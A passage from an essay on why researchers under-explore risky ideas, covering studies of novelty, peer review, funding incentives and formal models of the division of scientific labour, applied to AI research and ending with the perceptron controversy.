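One of their examples is a paper on how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts in the body. The paper cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The paper's novelty score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field. It also became one of the most cited papers in its field and prompted studies of the drug as a treatment for cancer.

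89% of papers made no new combination. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field, then compared these papers with those that made no new combinations, adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration.

| Outcome after 15 years | Odds for highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Among the 1% most cited in the field | 57% higher |
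| In the top 10% for citations, not the middle 80% | 18% higher |
| In the bottom 10% for citations, not the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| Top 1% for citations from other fields | 95% higher |
| Top 1% for citations from its own field | no significant difference |

Novel work is therefore more likely to do either very well or poorly. The 57% is a relative increase in a small chance. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming one of the most cited, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.6%, so more than 98 in 100 highly novel papers would still not be among the most cited.

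Highly novel papers are a worse choice for her than the averages suggest, because their citation advantage comes late. They were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited when citations were counted over less than three years, and they had a significant advantage only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers, which made at least one new combination but were not in the top 1% for novelty, needed at least nine years. Within their own field, highly novel papers were at a disadvantage for the first seven years, and a researcher's own field usually supplies most of the people who decide whether to hire her. Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals. For highly novel papers, the journal's Impact Factor, a measure of how often researchers cite its recent articles, was about 17% lower than for comparable papers.

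Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the delay. People committed to an existing paradigm may resist the work, or other researchers may just need time to understand and use it. Their results fit both. An employer who waited longer before judging the work would reduce the harm in either case, but choosing less partisan reviewers would help only if the cause is resistance.

The measure probably makes novel work look more successful than it is. Wang and colleagues counted a new combination only if somebody used it again within three years, to exclude trivial ones. This rule also excludes serious attempts that nobody followed up, although the team checked its main results against other choices. The measure would also miss a paper that introduces a new instrument but cites only conventional journals.

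The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* examined the citation histories of 450,000 papers indexed in 1980 and found that few were rarely cited for five years and then heavily cited over the next 15. This appears to contradict the findings above, but both results can be right. A paper can harm its author's career just by looking slightly worse than the competition in the two or three years before she applies for a job.

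### How reviewers score an unfamiliar idea

Before any of this, she may need a grant, and reviewers will have to judge her idea without seeing results. Success rates are low even for good proposals. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund fewer than one application in six, and that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects.

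Boudreau and colleagues redesigned a real grant competition at a US medical school for research on hormone-related disease. It attracted 150 proposals of about six pages each. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers to each score 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and applicants didn't know who their reviewers were.

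Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, so they could measure how a reviewer's expertise affects the score. Reviewers whose publications were closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. This counts against the view that reviewers protect a paradigm by favouring work like their own. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts see more of a proposal's flaws. They also discuss contrary evidence from NIH committees, which were more likely to fund applications that cited committee members. Unlike the reviewers in the experiment, those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together, and either difference might explain the opposite result.

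The team measured each proposal's novelty as the fraction of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature, using standard medical keywords assigned by a librarian. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty for novelty came largely from the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line model, which misses this curve, puts the most novel proposals about 2.7 points below the least novel.

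This is probably the most direct evidence that reviewers penalise unfamiliar ideas, but it is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random, so the team had to adjust for other differences between them. It had the necessary applicant details only for some submissions from its own university, which left 689 scores. At an average of 14.2 reviewers each, that is about 49 proposals, of which perhaps ten were highly novel. The model also adjusts for many variables for such a small sample, including individual keywords, the applicant's publications and the number of figures. Boudreau and colleagues report that adding further controls hardly changed the estimate, but it would be good to test the result in a competition with hundreds of novel proposals.

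Even if reviewers do penalize novelty, they may be right to, because highly novel projects may have worse prospects on average. Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they argue that reviewers should then disagree more about novel proposals, because the outcomes vary more. In fact, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that reviewers can't see the small chance of a very large success. If so, neither a high average score nor a wide spread of scores would help a funder who wants long shots identify them.

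Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. It averages out individual quirks, but not the error that remains if most experts misjudge new ideas in the same direction. Hiding applicants' names doesn't help either, because the reviewers in this experiment never knew them. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers on what the funder wants and giving them a statistical measure of each proposal's novelty.

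A funder could also draw lots among the proposals that meet a minimum standard, so that small differences in score don't decide who gets money. This seems sensible because scores are noisy. In the experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. But reviewers would still set the minimum, and a penalty of two or three points could put a novel proposal below it. A lottery also wouldn't help applicants who never propose their riskier idea because they expect it to be rejected.

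### What changes the choice

Risky work is therefore a poor bet for many researchers. Finding out whether this is why they avoid it requires comparing researchers whose rewards differ.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding life scientists. An NIH grant pays for a defined project with promised results, is reviewed fairly soon, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, chooses people instead of projects, gives them a lot of freedom, and tolerates early failure if they eventually succeed. According to a blog post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the economists studied 73 scientists whom HHMI supported in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and followed their work until 2006.

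HHMI chose scientists who were already highly regarded, so comparing them directly with other scientists would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore built a comparison group of accomplished NIH-funded scientists, giving more weight to those whose records were most like those of the HHMI scientists. They then compared the change in each group's output rather than its level. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and their topics shifted in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of research.

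The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in a scientist's record, not for anything else HHMI's selectors noticed, such as an unusually good plan for the next ten years. HHMI also gives its scientists freedom, a longer horizon and a prestigious name, so the study can't show how much of the change came from tolerance of failure.

Ederer and Manso isolated the effect of pay in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand, where they could keep refining a familiar strategy or look for a better one. Some received a fixed wage, some received standard performance pay, and the rest had a contract that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. People on this last contract explored more, were more likely to discover a new business strategy, and performed better than the other two groups.

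People on a fixed wage lost nothing by failing, yet they explored less than people who could fail early and still gain from succeeding later. Fear of failure therefore does not fully explain why people avoid exploring. A secure job may not be enough to make researchers adventurous if nobody rewards them for a discovery.

Running a lemonade stand for about an hour is very different from choosing a research programme. A single team ran the experiment, and a replication with the same task and the same three kinds of pay began in March 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*. But the experiment assigned its incentives cleanly to people doing an artificial task, while the HHMI study observed real scientists whose incentives came with other things that could have affected their work. Because the two studies have opposite weaknesses,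 their agreement makes it more likely that incentives change how much people explore.

Besides money, a reluctance to challenge a living leader apparently keeps outsiders out of some lines of research. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died prematurely. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in those areas, while people who had never worked with them published more. The newcomers drew on a different body of earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Better grants for risky work wouldn't directly remove the reluctance to challenge a leader.

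Foster and colleagues recommend separating job security from productivity early in a career, as Bell Labs did, and funding scientists instead of projects. The lemonade-stand result suggests adding a large reward for eventual success. Funders would still have to decide whom to trust, though. HHMI's scientists had already succeeded, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if a funder gave the same freedom to our researcher with no permanent job.

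### Does this hold in AI?

An AI researcher can often find out within weeks whether an idea works on a small scale, and can put a paper online as soon as she has written it, so a failed project should take less of her time. This speed encourages exploration only if the standard for being hired doesn't rise with it. In the earlier example, five risky projects gave a 32% chance of the three papers needed for a job. If faster experiments let her attempt ten, her chance rises to 83%. But her competitors can work faster too. If employers respond by expecting six papers, her chance with ten risky projects falls to 17%, lower than the original 32%, while ten safe projects would give her a 97% chance.

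There is some evidence that standards did rise. Between November 2022 and May 2023, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Interviewees said that junior researchers faced growing pressure to publish, and that this reinforced the field's current methods because work further from the norm takes longer to yield a paper. Some described doing safe projects early in their careers as a hedge against riskier, longer ones.

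Interviewees also described a cycle that begins when many researchers apply an influential paper's method to one task after another. They called this "picking the low-hanging fruit", and most thought it low-status work, although one joked that their own examples of it were their most cited papers. Eventually the obvious applications run out, and new ones become harder to publish. Researchers then turn to the method's flaws or try new designs, until one of these efforts produces the next influential paper.

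If this is right, safe projects in AI run out fairly quickly, and researchers have a reason to explore every few years even without special funding. That would differ from biomedicine. But Gururaja and colleagues use "explore" more broadly than March did. They include people who study bias in the leading method or make it run on less data, which still keeps the method. Such work might reveal the kind of anomaly that Kuhn thought leads to a new paradigm, but it doesn't test an alternative. Interviewees also disagreed about whether scaling counts as exploration. Most of those who discussed it considered it exploitation because it was a reliable recipe, while a minority considered it exploration because large models had begun to do surprising things.

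The interviews only partly support the biomedical findings on peer review. Some interviewees thought that reviewers favour incremental work because they have a stake in the current methods, and one said that trying to break the paradigm brings bad reviews, which are "fatal these days". Far more complained about the field's growth, which has left much of the reviewing to inexperienced junior researchers. A benchmark gain is the one result that researchers don't have to defend further to such reviewers. The interviews include only people with at least three publications, so they leave out anyone whose research career ended early because of bad reviews.

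Reviewing in AI is noisy. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. This inconsistency hurts researchers who pursue new ideas, though it isn't evidence of bias against those ideas. A researcher with five routine papers can expect her good and bad luck to balance out to some extent. If she has spent the same time on one ambitious paper, a single unlucky set of reviews can leave her with no accepted paper that year.

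Software has made the safe choice even more attractive. Interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that new students once needed about six months to get started and now need a few weeks, and that some students match the best published results within an hour of starting on a problem. Shared code and pretrained models make this possible, and they are all built around the leading methods. Researchers who want to try a method that these tools don't support have to write much of the code themselves, and then compete with people who didn't have to. The biomedical studies found that risky projects were less likely to succeed, and in AI such projects may also take many times more effort to attempt.

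Older interviewees remembered a period of patient funding, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work without asking for deliverables and judged systems by whether they did something no machine had done before. One said this changed in 2001, when a new director began to require measured results every year. Some regretted the change and blamed the attitudes behind it for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others said the measurements rescued the field from elegant techniques that didn't work. These are memories of a period when much else changed, so they can't establish what effect the funding had, but they do show that long-term funding can also protect a bad method.

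The biomedical studies apply better to university AI researchers than to employees of frontier labs. An employee may not need publications or grants, and her manager could in principle give her the terms that HHMI offers. But she does need compute. A design that works well only at large scale can fail a small test, so she has to persuade whoever allocates compute to approve a large one before she has good results to show. The applicants in Boudreau's experiment were in the same position, and their most novel ideas received the worst scores.

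## When do sensible individual choices leave a field exploring too little?

Even if reviewers stopped marking down unfamiliar ideas and employers waited for slow work to pay off, researchers might still explore too little, because the choice that is best for each of them may not be best for the field. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of this problem. In some of the models a field ignores a method it should have tried, while in others it divides its effort almost perfectly. Comparing the models is useful because it shows which assumptions lead to each outcome.

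### The bandit problem

In the simplest model, one researcher chooses between a method with a known yield and a method nobody has tried. This is called a bandit problem, after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler can find out how often a machine pays only by playing it.

Suppose method A reliably yields 10 units of progress a year. Method B has a 10% chance of yielding 15 units a year and a 90% chance of yielding nothing, and a year's work is enough to find out which. A year on B produces 1.5 units on average, so trying it sacrifices an average of 8.5 units. The researcher gains a 10% chance of 5 extra units in every later year, which is worth 0.5 units a year on average. It therefore takes 17 further years to make up the expected loss. A researcher on a five-year contract should stay with A, while an institute that plans for 30 years and accepts the same estimates should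 try B.

People who plan far ahead usually still give later years less weight. Let next year count $\delta$ times as much as this year, and let $K$ be the yearly yield of A at which trying B is exactly worthwhile. Then staying with A for ever must be worth the same as trying B for a year and keeping whichever method is better:

$$\frac{K}{1-\delta} = 1.5 + \frac{\delta\,(0.1 \times 15 + 0.9K)}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K = \frac{1.5}{1-0.9\delta}$$

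Someone who cares only about this year should try B only if A yields less than 1.5. This threshold rises to 7.9 with $\delta = 0.9$, to 10.3 with $\delta = 0.95$, and to 13.8 with $\delta = 0.99$. Statisticians call it the Gittins index. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate resources, traces the theory to work that Gittins and Weitzman published in 1979.

In this model, a good method A stops people from trying B, and there is some evidence that this happens in genetics. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues found that diseases for which early data pointed to a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases for which early efforts had failed. To test whether the early data caused this difference, they used the fact that some human genes overlap with those of laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so researchers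 collect data on them first, whether or not they are the most important. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

### Ten researchers and two methods

A field has many researchers, so it can try a second approach without giving up the first. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that a community may divide its effort badly even if every member is rational. He imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. If the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 in the morning and an experiment at noon reversed those odds, rational chemists would all work on phlogiston until they heard the result, and then all switch to Lavoisier's theory. Anyone directing the research would want some chemists working on each theory throughout.

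Kitcher's point requires only that some people work on the less likely theory, not that they believe it. He gives the example of Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out.

Take a field of ten researchers, with $n$ of them on method A and $m$ on method B. The methods succeed or fail independently, with these probabilities:

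$$P_A = \frac{0.8n}{n+1}, \qquad P_B = \frac{0.4m}{m+1}$$

The field succeeds if at least one method works, which has probability $1-(1-P_A)(1-P_B)$.

| On A | On B | A works | B works | Field succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.727 | 0 | 0.727 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.776 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.711 | 0.267 | 0.788 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.686 | 0.320 | 0.786 |

If everyone joins the likelier method, the field succeeds with probability 0.727. The best it can do is 0.790, with three people on B.

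The researchers' choices depend on their rewards. Suppose each successful method earns one unit of reward, shared equally among those who worked on it. Someone on A then expects $0.8/(n+1)$ and someone on B expects $0.4/(m+1)$. With seven on A and three on B, everybody expects 0.1. Moving from A to B would lower a researcher's expected reward to 0.08, and moving from B to A would lower it to 0.089, so nobody moves. This is also the best division, and the researchers reach it through self-interest, without anyone organising it.

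Kitcher reached a similar conclusion with different assumptions. In his version at most one method can work, and a method's chance of success rises with the number of people $n$ as $p(1-e^{-kn})$, where $p$ is the most it could ever reach and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. With $N$ people in all, the best number on A is

$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln(p_A/p_B)}{2k}$$

The better method should get a fixed number of extra people, however large the field is. If A is twice as promising as B and $k = 0.1$, A should have about seven more people than B, whether the field has 20 members or 200. Researchers competing for a prize would instead divide roughly in proportion to the methods' promise, so about two to one. In a large field the difference between these two splits hardly matters, because both methods already have nearly all the people they can use.

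Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that science already has roughly this kind of reward. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and those close behind get little or none. Strevens explains the rule as a way to allocate resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

The perfect result in the ten-researcher example is partly luck, because two errors cancel. The first draws too many people to A, because those who join have no reason to care that they take part of their colleagues' share. The second draws too many to B, because its researchers get a full unit even when A has also worked and the field no longer needs B. If the field had only one unit to give, and two successful methods were equally likely to win it, eight people would choose A and two would choose B. The field would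 still do almost as well, at 0.788.

A more serious problem is that pioneers may not keep their credit. Suppose B's pioneers get only half of it because other people take over the result. One researcher on B would then expect 0.1, but a second would lower that to 0.067 each, less than the 0.08 that people on A expect. So nine researchers work on A and one on B, and the field's chance of success falls to 0.776. If pioneers kept less than about 36% of the credit, nobody would work on B at all.

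Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, make a related objection to Strevens, arguing that the priority rule's effects depend on how news of a discovery spreads through a community, and that the rule can disadvantage some researchers. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's arguments assume that published findings replicate, even though the priority rule discourages people from checking whether they do. If a false success earns as much credit as a real one, the reward draws people to methods that produce announcements.

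The first person to try B provides most of the benefit in this example, raising the field's chance of success by nearly 5 percentage points. The next two together add only 1.4. In a field of 100 with the same formulas, the chance of success is 0.792 if everyone works on A and 0.871 with the best split between A and B. Putting ten people on B achieves about 96% of that gain, so a field with 90% of its people on one method could be dividing its effort almost perfectly.

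### When one person is not enough

That reassuring result depends on early work being the most productive. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Let $M$ be the number of people a method needs to reach its full promise $p$, and let $x = m/M$. Up to that number, the chance of success is

$$P(m) = p\,(3x^2 - 2x^3)$$

Imagine 100 researchers who all work on method A, which has a 60% chance of success. Method B has a 30% chance if at least 20 people work on it, and at most one of the two can succeed. As long as each method has 20 people, the field's total chance of success is 90%. But a researcher on A expects a reward of 0.6/100, or 0.006, and would expect only about 0.002 by moving to B alone. So everyone stays on A, and the field's chance of success remains 60%.

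If three people move together, each can expect slightly more than 0.006. The next person to join does better still, and the field eventually settles with about two thirds of its members on A and a third on B. Kitcher concluded that some autocracy may help, since the head of a laboratory can move a whole group at once. Larger projects need larger laboratories. In a field of 1,000 where B needs 200 people, the group would need 30 members.

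People who don't respond to these incentives could also start the move. In simulations, Weisberg and Muldoon (*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, 2009) found that mavericks, who avoid approaches others have already tried, make more conventional researchers more productive. They concluded that a mix of the two is best in many areas of research. In the example above, three people who ignored their own chances of a reward would be enough to get B started.

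### Can good communication end exploration too early?

The ten researchers knew each method's odds, but real researchers have to estimate them, and a wrong estimate may never get corrected. If the ten believed that B could succeed at most 14% of the time instead of 40%, none of them would work on it, and nobody would discover the error.

Kevin Zollman applied this idea to groups that share their results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he describes four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two researchers above 50% test it. The new treatment is better, but by chance both get mildly bad results. Each result cuts the odds that the new treatment is better by a third.

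The most optimistic researcher, who started out 66% confident that the new treatment was better, would still be about 56% confident after her own result and would keep testing. When she also hears about her colleague's result, her confidence falls to 46% and she stops. Nobody is then testing the new treatment, and more work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. If the new treatment is better, there is a 16% chance of two such unlucky results.

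Zollman then simulated larger groups, comparing a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. The ring was more likely to settle on the better method, but it took much longer. He also tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, those with fewer connections were again slower and more reliable. After disappointing results, four times as many people changed method in the complete network of six as in the most reliable one. When the old method really was the better one, every network eventually settled on it, so limiting communication only wasted time.

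Zollman published a version with more flexible beliefs in 2010. He concluded more generally that a field needs what he called transient diversity, a period in which people keep working on different methods before they reach agreement. Limited communication can produce it, and so can stubbornness, since people with firm beliefs are slower to give up after bad results. Combining the two worked badly, because researchers who were both isolated and stubborn often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

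*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's 2007 simulations with a wider range of assumptions. Zollman had compared an old method that works 50% of the time with a new one that works 50.1% of the time. A difference this small is very hard to detect. Even in 1,000 attempts, the new method has about a 46% chance of succeeding fewer than 500 times.

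With ten researchers who each make 1,000 attempts a round, the ring's advantage in reliability falls below 2 percentage points when the new method works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. A larger field also shrinks the advantage. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny difference between the methods, researchers in the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs, and those in the ring found it in every run. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

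Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when learning is especially difficult because there are few researchers, little data in each round and very similar methods. They never found the complete network to be more reliable than the ring in these simulations, so Zollman's result stands, but it applies much more narrowly than he suggested. They also point out that it is odd to hide data from people who already have too little. It would be better to have some stubborn or adventurous researchers, or to demand more evidence before anyone abandons a method.

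Whether AI research has this problem depends on how many groups independently test the alternative, not on how many people work in the field. If a method needs an expensive training run and only four companies can afford one, the field is closer to Zollman's four medical researchers than to a community of 100, even though it has far more than 100 people.

Zollman's main historical example has also turned out to be doubtful. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was poorly suited to detecting the relevant kind. Researchers concentrated on stomach acid as the cause of ulcers for about 30 years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was mainly responsible. On the usual account, Palmer's paper persuaded too many people too quickly.

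Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". Most researchers had apparently already abandoned the bacterial theory or never taken it up. Palmer's paper is therefore unlikely to have ended an active line of research, though the search covered only English-language papers in one database. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement example will be easy to find, because a widely read mistake also reaches more people who might notice it.

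Radomski and colleagues' history of ulcer research fits the bandit problem better than it fits Zollman's model. Early claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, while treatments that reduced acid seemed to help. Surgery to cut the nerve that controls acid secretion remained the most effective treatment until the late 1970s. Radomski and colleagues don't claim to have established why the bacterial theory declined, and psychological explanations of ulcers were also popular. But a treatment that worked fairly well could have kept people from looking for a better one, no matter how quickly results spread.

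### Leaving exploration to others

The researchers in Zollman's model never try a method they think is worse. Sometimes they should, because the trial would provide useful information, but that information is just as useful to them if somebody else runs the trial.

In the bandit example, a researcher with five years to work loses 6.5 units on average by spending the first year on B. The trial itself loses 8.5 units, and the chance of finding a better method is worth 2 over the remaining four years. If nine colleagues can also use the result, each of them gains 2 as well, so the ten together gain 11.5. The trial is worthwhile for the group, but each researcher would prefer to stay with A and read about someone else's result.

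Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, used simulations to challenge the common assumption that science is most efficient when institutions let scientists choose for themselves. They found that encouraging unpopular, risky work sometimes improved the outcome. The simulated researchers usually chose the method with the best average results so far, but with some fixed probability they tried the other one. When they rarely explored, groups of eight did better in a ring, where each saw only two neighbours' results, than in a complete network, where everyone saw all the results. This matched Zollman's earlier work. When they explored often, the complete network did better, so a field that explores enough can share its results freely.

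This result also depends on learning being difficult. One method always yielded zero, while the other averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 9, so its results were mostly noise. Rosenstock and colleagues tested a version in which each researcher makes 50 attempts per round. The better method then has about a 22% chance of averaging less than zero in its first round and so looking worse than the alternative. If its true average is 4, that chance drops below 0.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues found that how researchers were connected mattered less as the true average rose or the noise fell. But the incentive to let others explore doesn't depend on noise, because in the bandit example a single year is enough to settle the question.

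Encouraging diversity has drawbacks too. In *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023), Wu and O'Connor note that whatever keeps researchers working on different methods can also delay agreement on a good one. The delay is harmful if the leading method is the best. In the bandit example, the odds against B are nine to one, so a group that keeps testing it after a clear failure loses 10 units per person every year.

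### Lock-in

When researchers share a fixed reward, each person who joins a method makes it less attractive to the next. Popularity can also have the opposite effect, because a widely used method gets better tools, more trained people and more compatible equipment. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Brian Arthur's work on it explains how an accident early in a technology's history can make one design dominant regardless of its merits, as Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) summarise in *A narrowing of AI research?*

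Suppose newcomers to a field arrive one at a time and choose between two methods, A and B. If the methods were equally popular, half the newcomers would get 6 more units of value from A and the other half would get 14 more from B, so B is better by 4 units on average. But each person already using a method adds one unit to its value for everyone who joins later.

At first, people choose whichever of two methods, A or B, suits them. If A happens to get 15 more users than B, even people who prefer B choose A, and from then on everyone does. B locks in the same way once it leads by 7. If newcomers who prefer A and newcomers who prefer B arrive in random order, the probability that A wins is $7/(7+15)$, or 32%. If A starts with a lead of 8, perhaps because it was invented first, the probability is 68%.

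Everyone in this example chooses sensibly and knows exactly how good both methods are, so more information or less biased reviewers wouldn't help. Once A leads by 1,000 users, a newcomer who is naturally suited to B would lose 986 units by choosing B. A large group could change the outcome by moving to B together. This is Kitcher's problem of critical mass again, except that here the group needed keeps growing.

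Klinger and colleagues give the QWERTY keyboard and the nuclear reactor as examples of early leads that reinforced themselves. Early military demand favoured the light-water reactor, a design less suitable for civilian use. They argue that AI has similar feedback, because success with deep learning brought in investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure, including hardware suited to the method. This shows that a lead can grow, but to show that a better method lost, one would have to know how well it would have performed with the same investment. Dominance can also end. Electric cars have begun to displace combustion engines after a century in which nearly all cars had them.

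### Research aimed at the wrong target

In the models so far, researchers choose between two ways to reach the same goal. Researchers can also choose the wrong goal if the reward for a project differs from its value to everyone. Klinger and colleagues summarise three economic models of this problem.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model (2016), competition puts too many researchers on problems that seem to offer high returns and too few on others. Suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth 100 or a problem worth 60, and each has a 50% chance of solving the one they choose. If both work on the larger problem, they have a 75% chance of solving it, so the expected value is 75 and each expects 37.5. If they split up, the total expected value rises to 80, but whoever takes the smaller problem expects only 30, so both choose the larger one. The second researcher to join adds only 25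 in expected value, and the other 12.5 they expect comes out of the first researcher's reward.

Bryan and Lemus (2017) consider discoveries that build on one another. In their model, firms race towards the research that yields most in the short term and neglect lines with larger long-term benefits. For example, one project might yield 10 units and allow no follow-up, while another yields 6 and makes a follow-up worth 20 possible. If ten firms are equally likely to win the follow-up, a firm that chooses the second project can expect only 6 + 2 = 8 units. It therefore chooses the first, although the second would eventually produce 26 units in total.

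Acemoglu (2011) studied researchers who can either develop the dominant technology or maintain a weaker alternative. They have strong incentives to work on the dominant one even when diversity would be better for society. Part of an alternative's value is that people can turn to it if circumstances change or the dominant technology turns out to have a serious defect. An alternative may therefore be valuable even if it never overtakes the dominant technology, but a researcher who maintains it gets little of that value.

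A single organisation that collected all the rewards would avoid some of these mistakes. It would put one researcher on each problem in the first example and choose the project with the valuable follow-up in the second. Large companies might therefore explore better than many small competitors. Klinger and colleagues expect the opposite, because companies have strong incentives to favour technologies they can deploy soon. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the later benefit a company expects to keep and how long it is willing to wait.

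### The conditions for too little exploration

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about a field.

| Feature of the field | Exploration tends to fall short if | Exploration may be adequate if |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | people count only the next few years | someone can wait decades and afford failures |
| Credit | others collect most of the benefit | pioneers keep most of it |
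| Popularity | each user makes a method more useful to the next | crowding lowers each person's reward |
| Early work | a few people can achieve almost nothing | a few people can show that a method works |
| Evidence | few groups test the alternative, and results are noisy | many groups test it, or the difference is large |

One unfavourable condition may do little harm, but two together can be much worse. When pioneers kept half their credit, one of the ten researchers still worked on B, and the field lost only 1.4 percentage points. If B had also needed several people before it achieved anything, nobody would have worked on it, and the field would have lost the whole benefit of a second method.

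When there are several alternatives, the share of people working outside the leading method is a poor guide to whether a field is exploring enough. In the simple example, ten people out of 100 were nearly enough because they all worked on B. If they were spread over ten methods that each need 20 people, each method would have less than 1% of its full promise.

The same field can therefore explore some methods well and others badly. An AI researcher who can test an idea in a week on a few chips doesn't need a long planning horizon or many collaborators, and dozens of others can repeat the test. When a method works only after an expensive training run, few groups can test it, anyone who tries it alone achieves little, and competitors who read the result can copy it without paying for the earlier failures. Researchers are most likely to under-explore these expensive methods, even in a field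 where people try thousands of new ideas every year.

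## How did AI change its leading method in the past?

AI has replaced its leading method about five times since the 1950s, sometimes with one that the field had neglected. The best-known example is neural networks, which most researchers gave up in the late 1960s, returned to in the late 1980s, dropped again in the 1990s, and have relied on since about 2012. Most of the other new methods grew out of the ones they replaced and were never neglected for long, so the history is weaker evidence against concentrating research on one method than it would be if every change had followed the pattern of neural networks.

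### The perceptron controversy

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, added a procedure for learning the weights from examples and called the result the perceptron. His Mark I machine had 400 light sensors and used electric motors to adjust its weights (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018, *Neurons Spike Back*). The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded the project.

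The founders of symbolic AI, who included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, wanted computers to reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. Their approach soon had far more money than other approaches. From 1964 to 1974, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what the Air Force and ARPA (as DARPA was then called) spent on AI research.

In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved limits on what a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can compute. The simplest example is "exclusive or", which should give 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single artificial neuron gives 1 whenever $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > t$. To get all four combinations of inputs right, it needs

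$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The two middle conditions imply that $w_1 + w_2$ is more than $2t$. Since $t$ isn't negative, the sum is also more than $t$, which contradicts the last condition. A second layer solves the problem, because one neuron can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and a third can subtract the second result from the first. But researchers had no good way to train such a network, and Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" was that adding layers would be unproductive.

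Two of the three main groups had left neural network research before the book came out, though the book has a reputation for ending the field. Olazaran (1991) found this in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* by interviewing people involved at the time. Bernard Widrow's group had struggled with neural network machines and was applying its learning procedure to antennas and telephone systems, with more success. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on with a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak, but he couldn't get the money for it. ONR could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, which had chosen symbolic AI, could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

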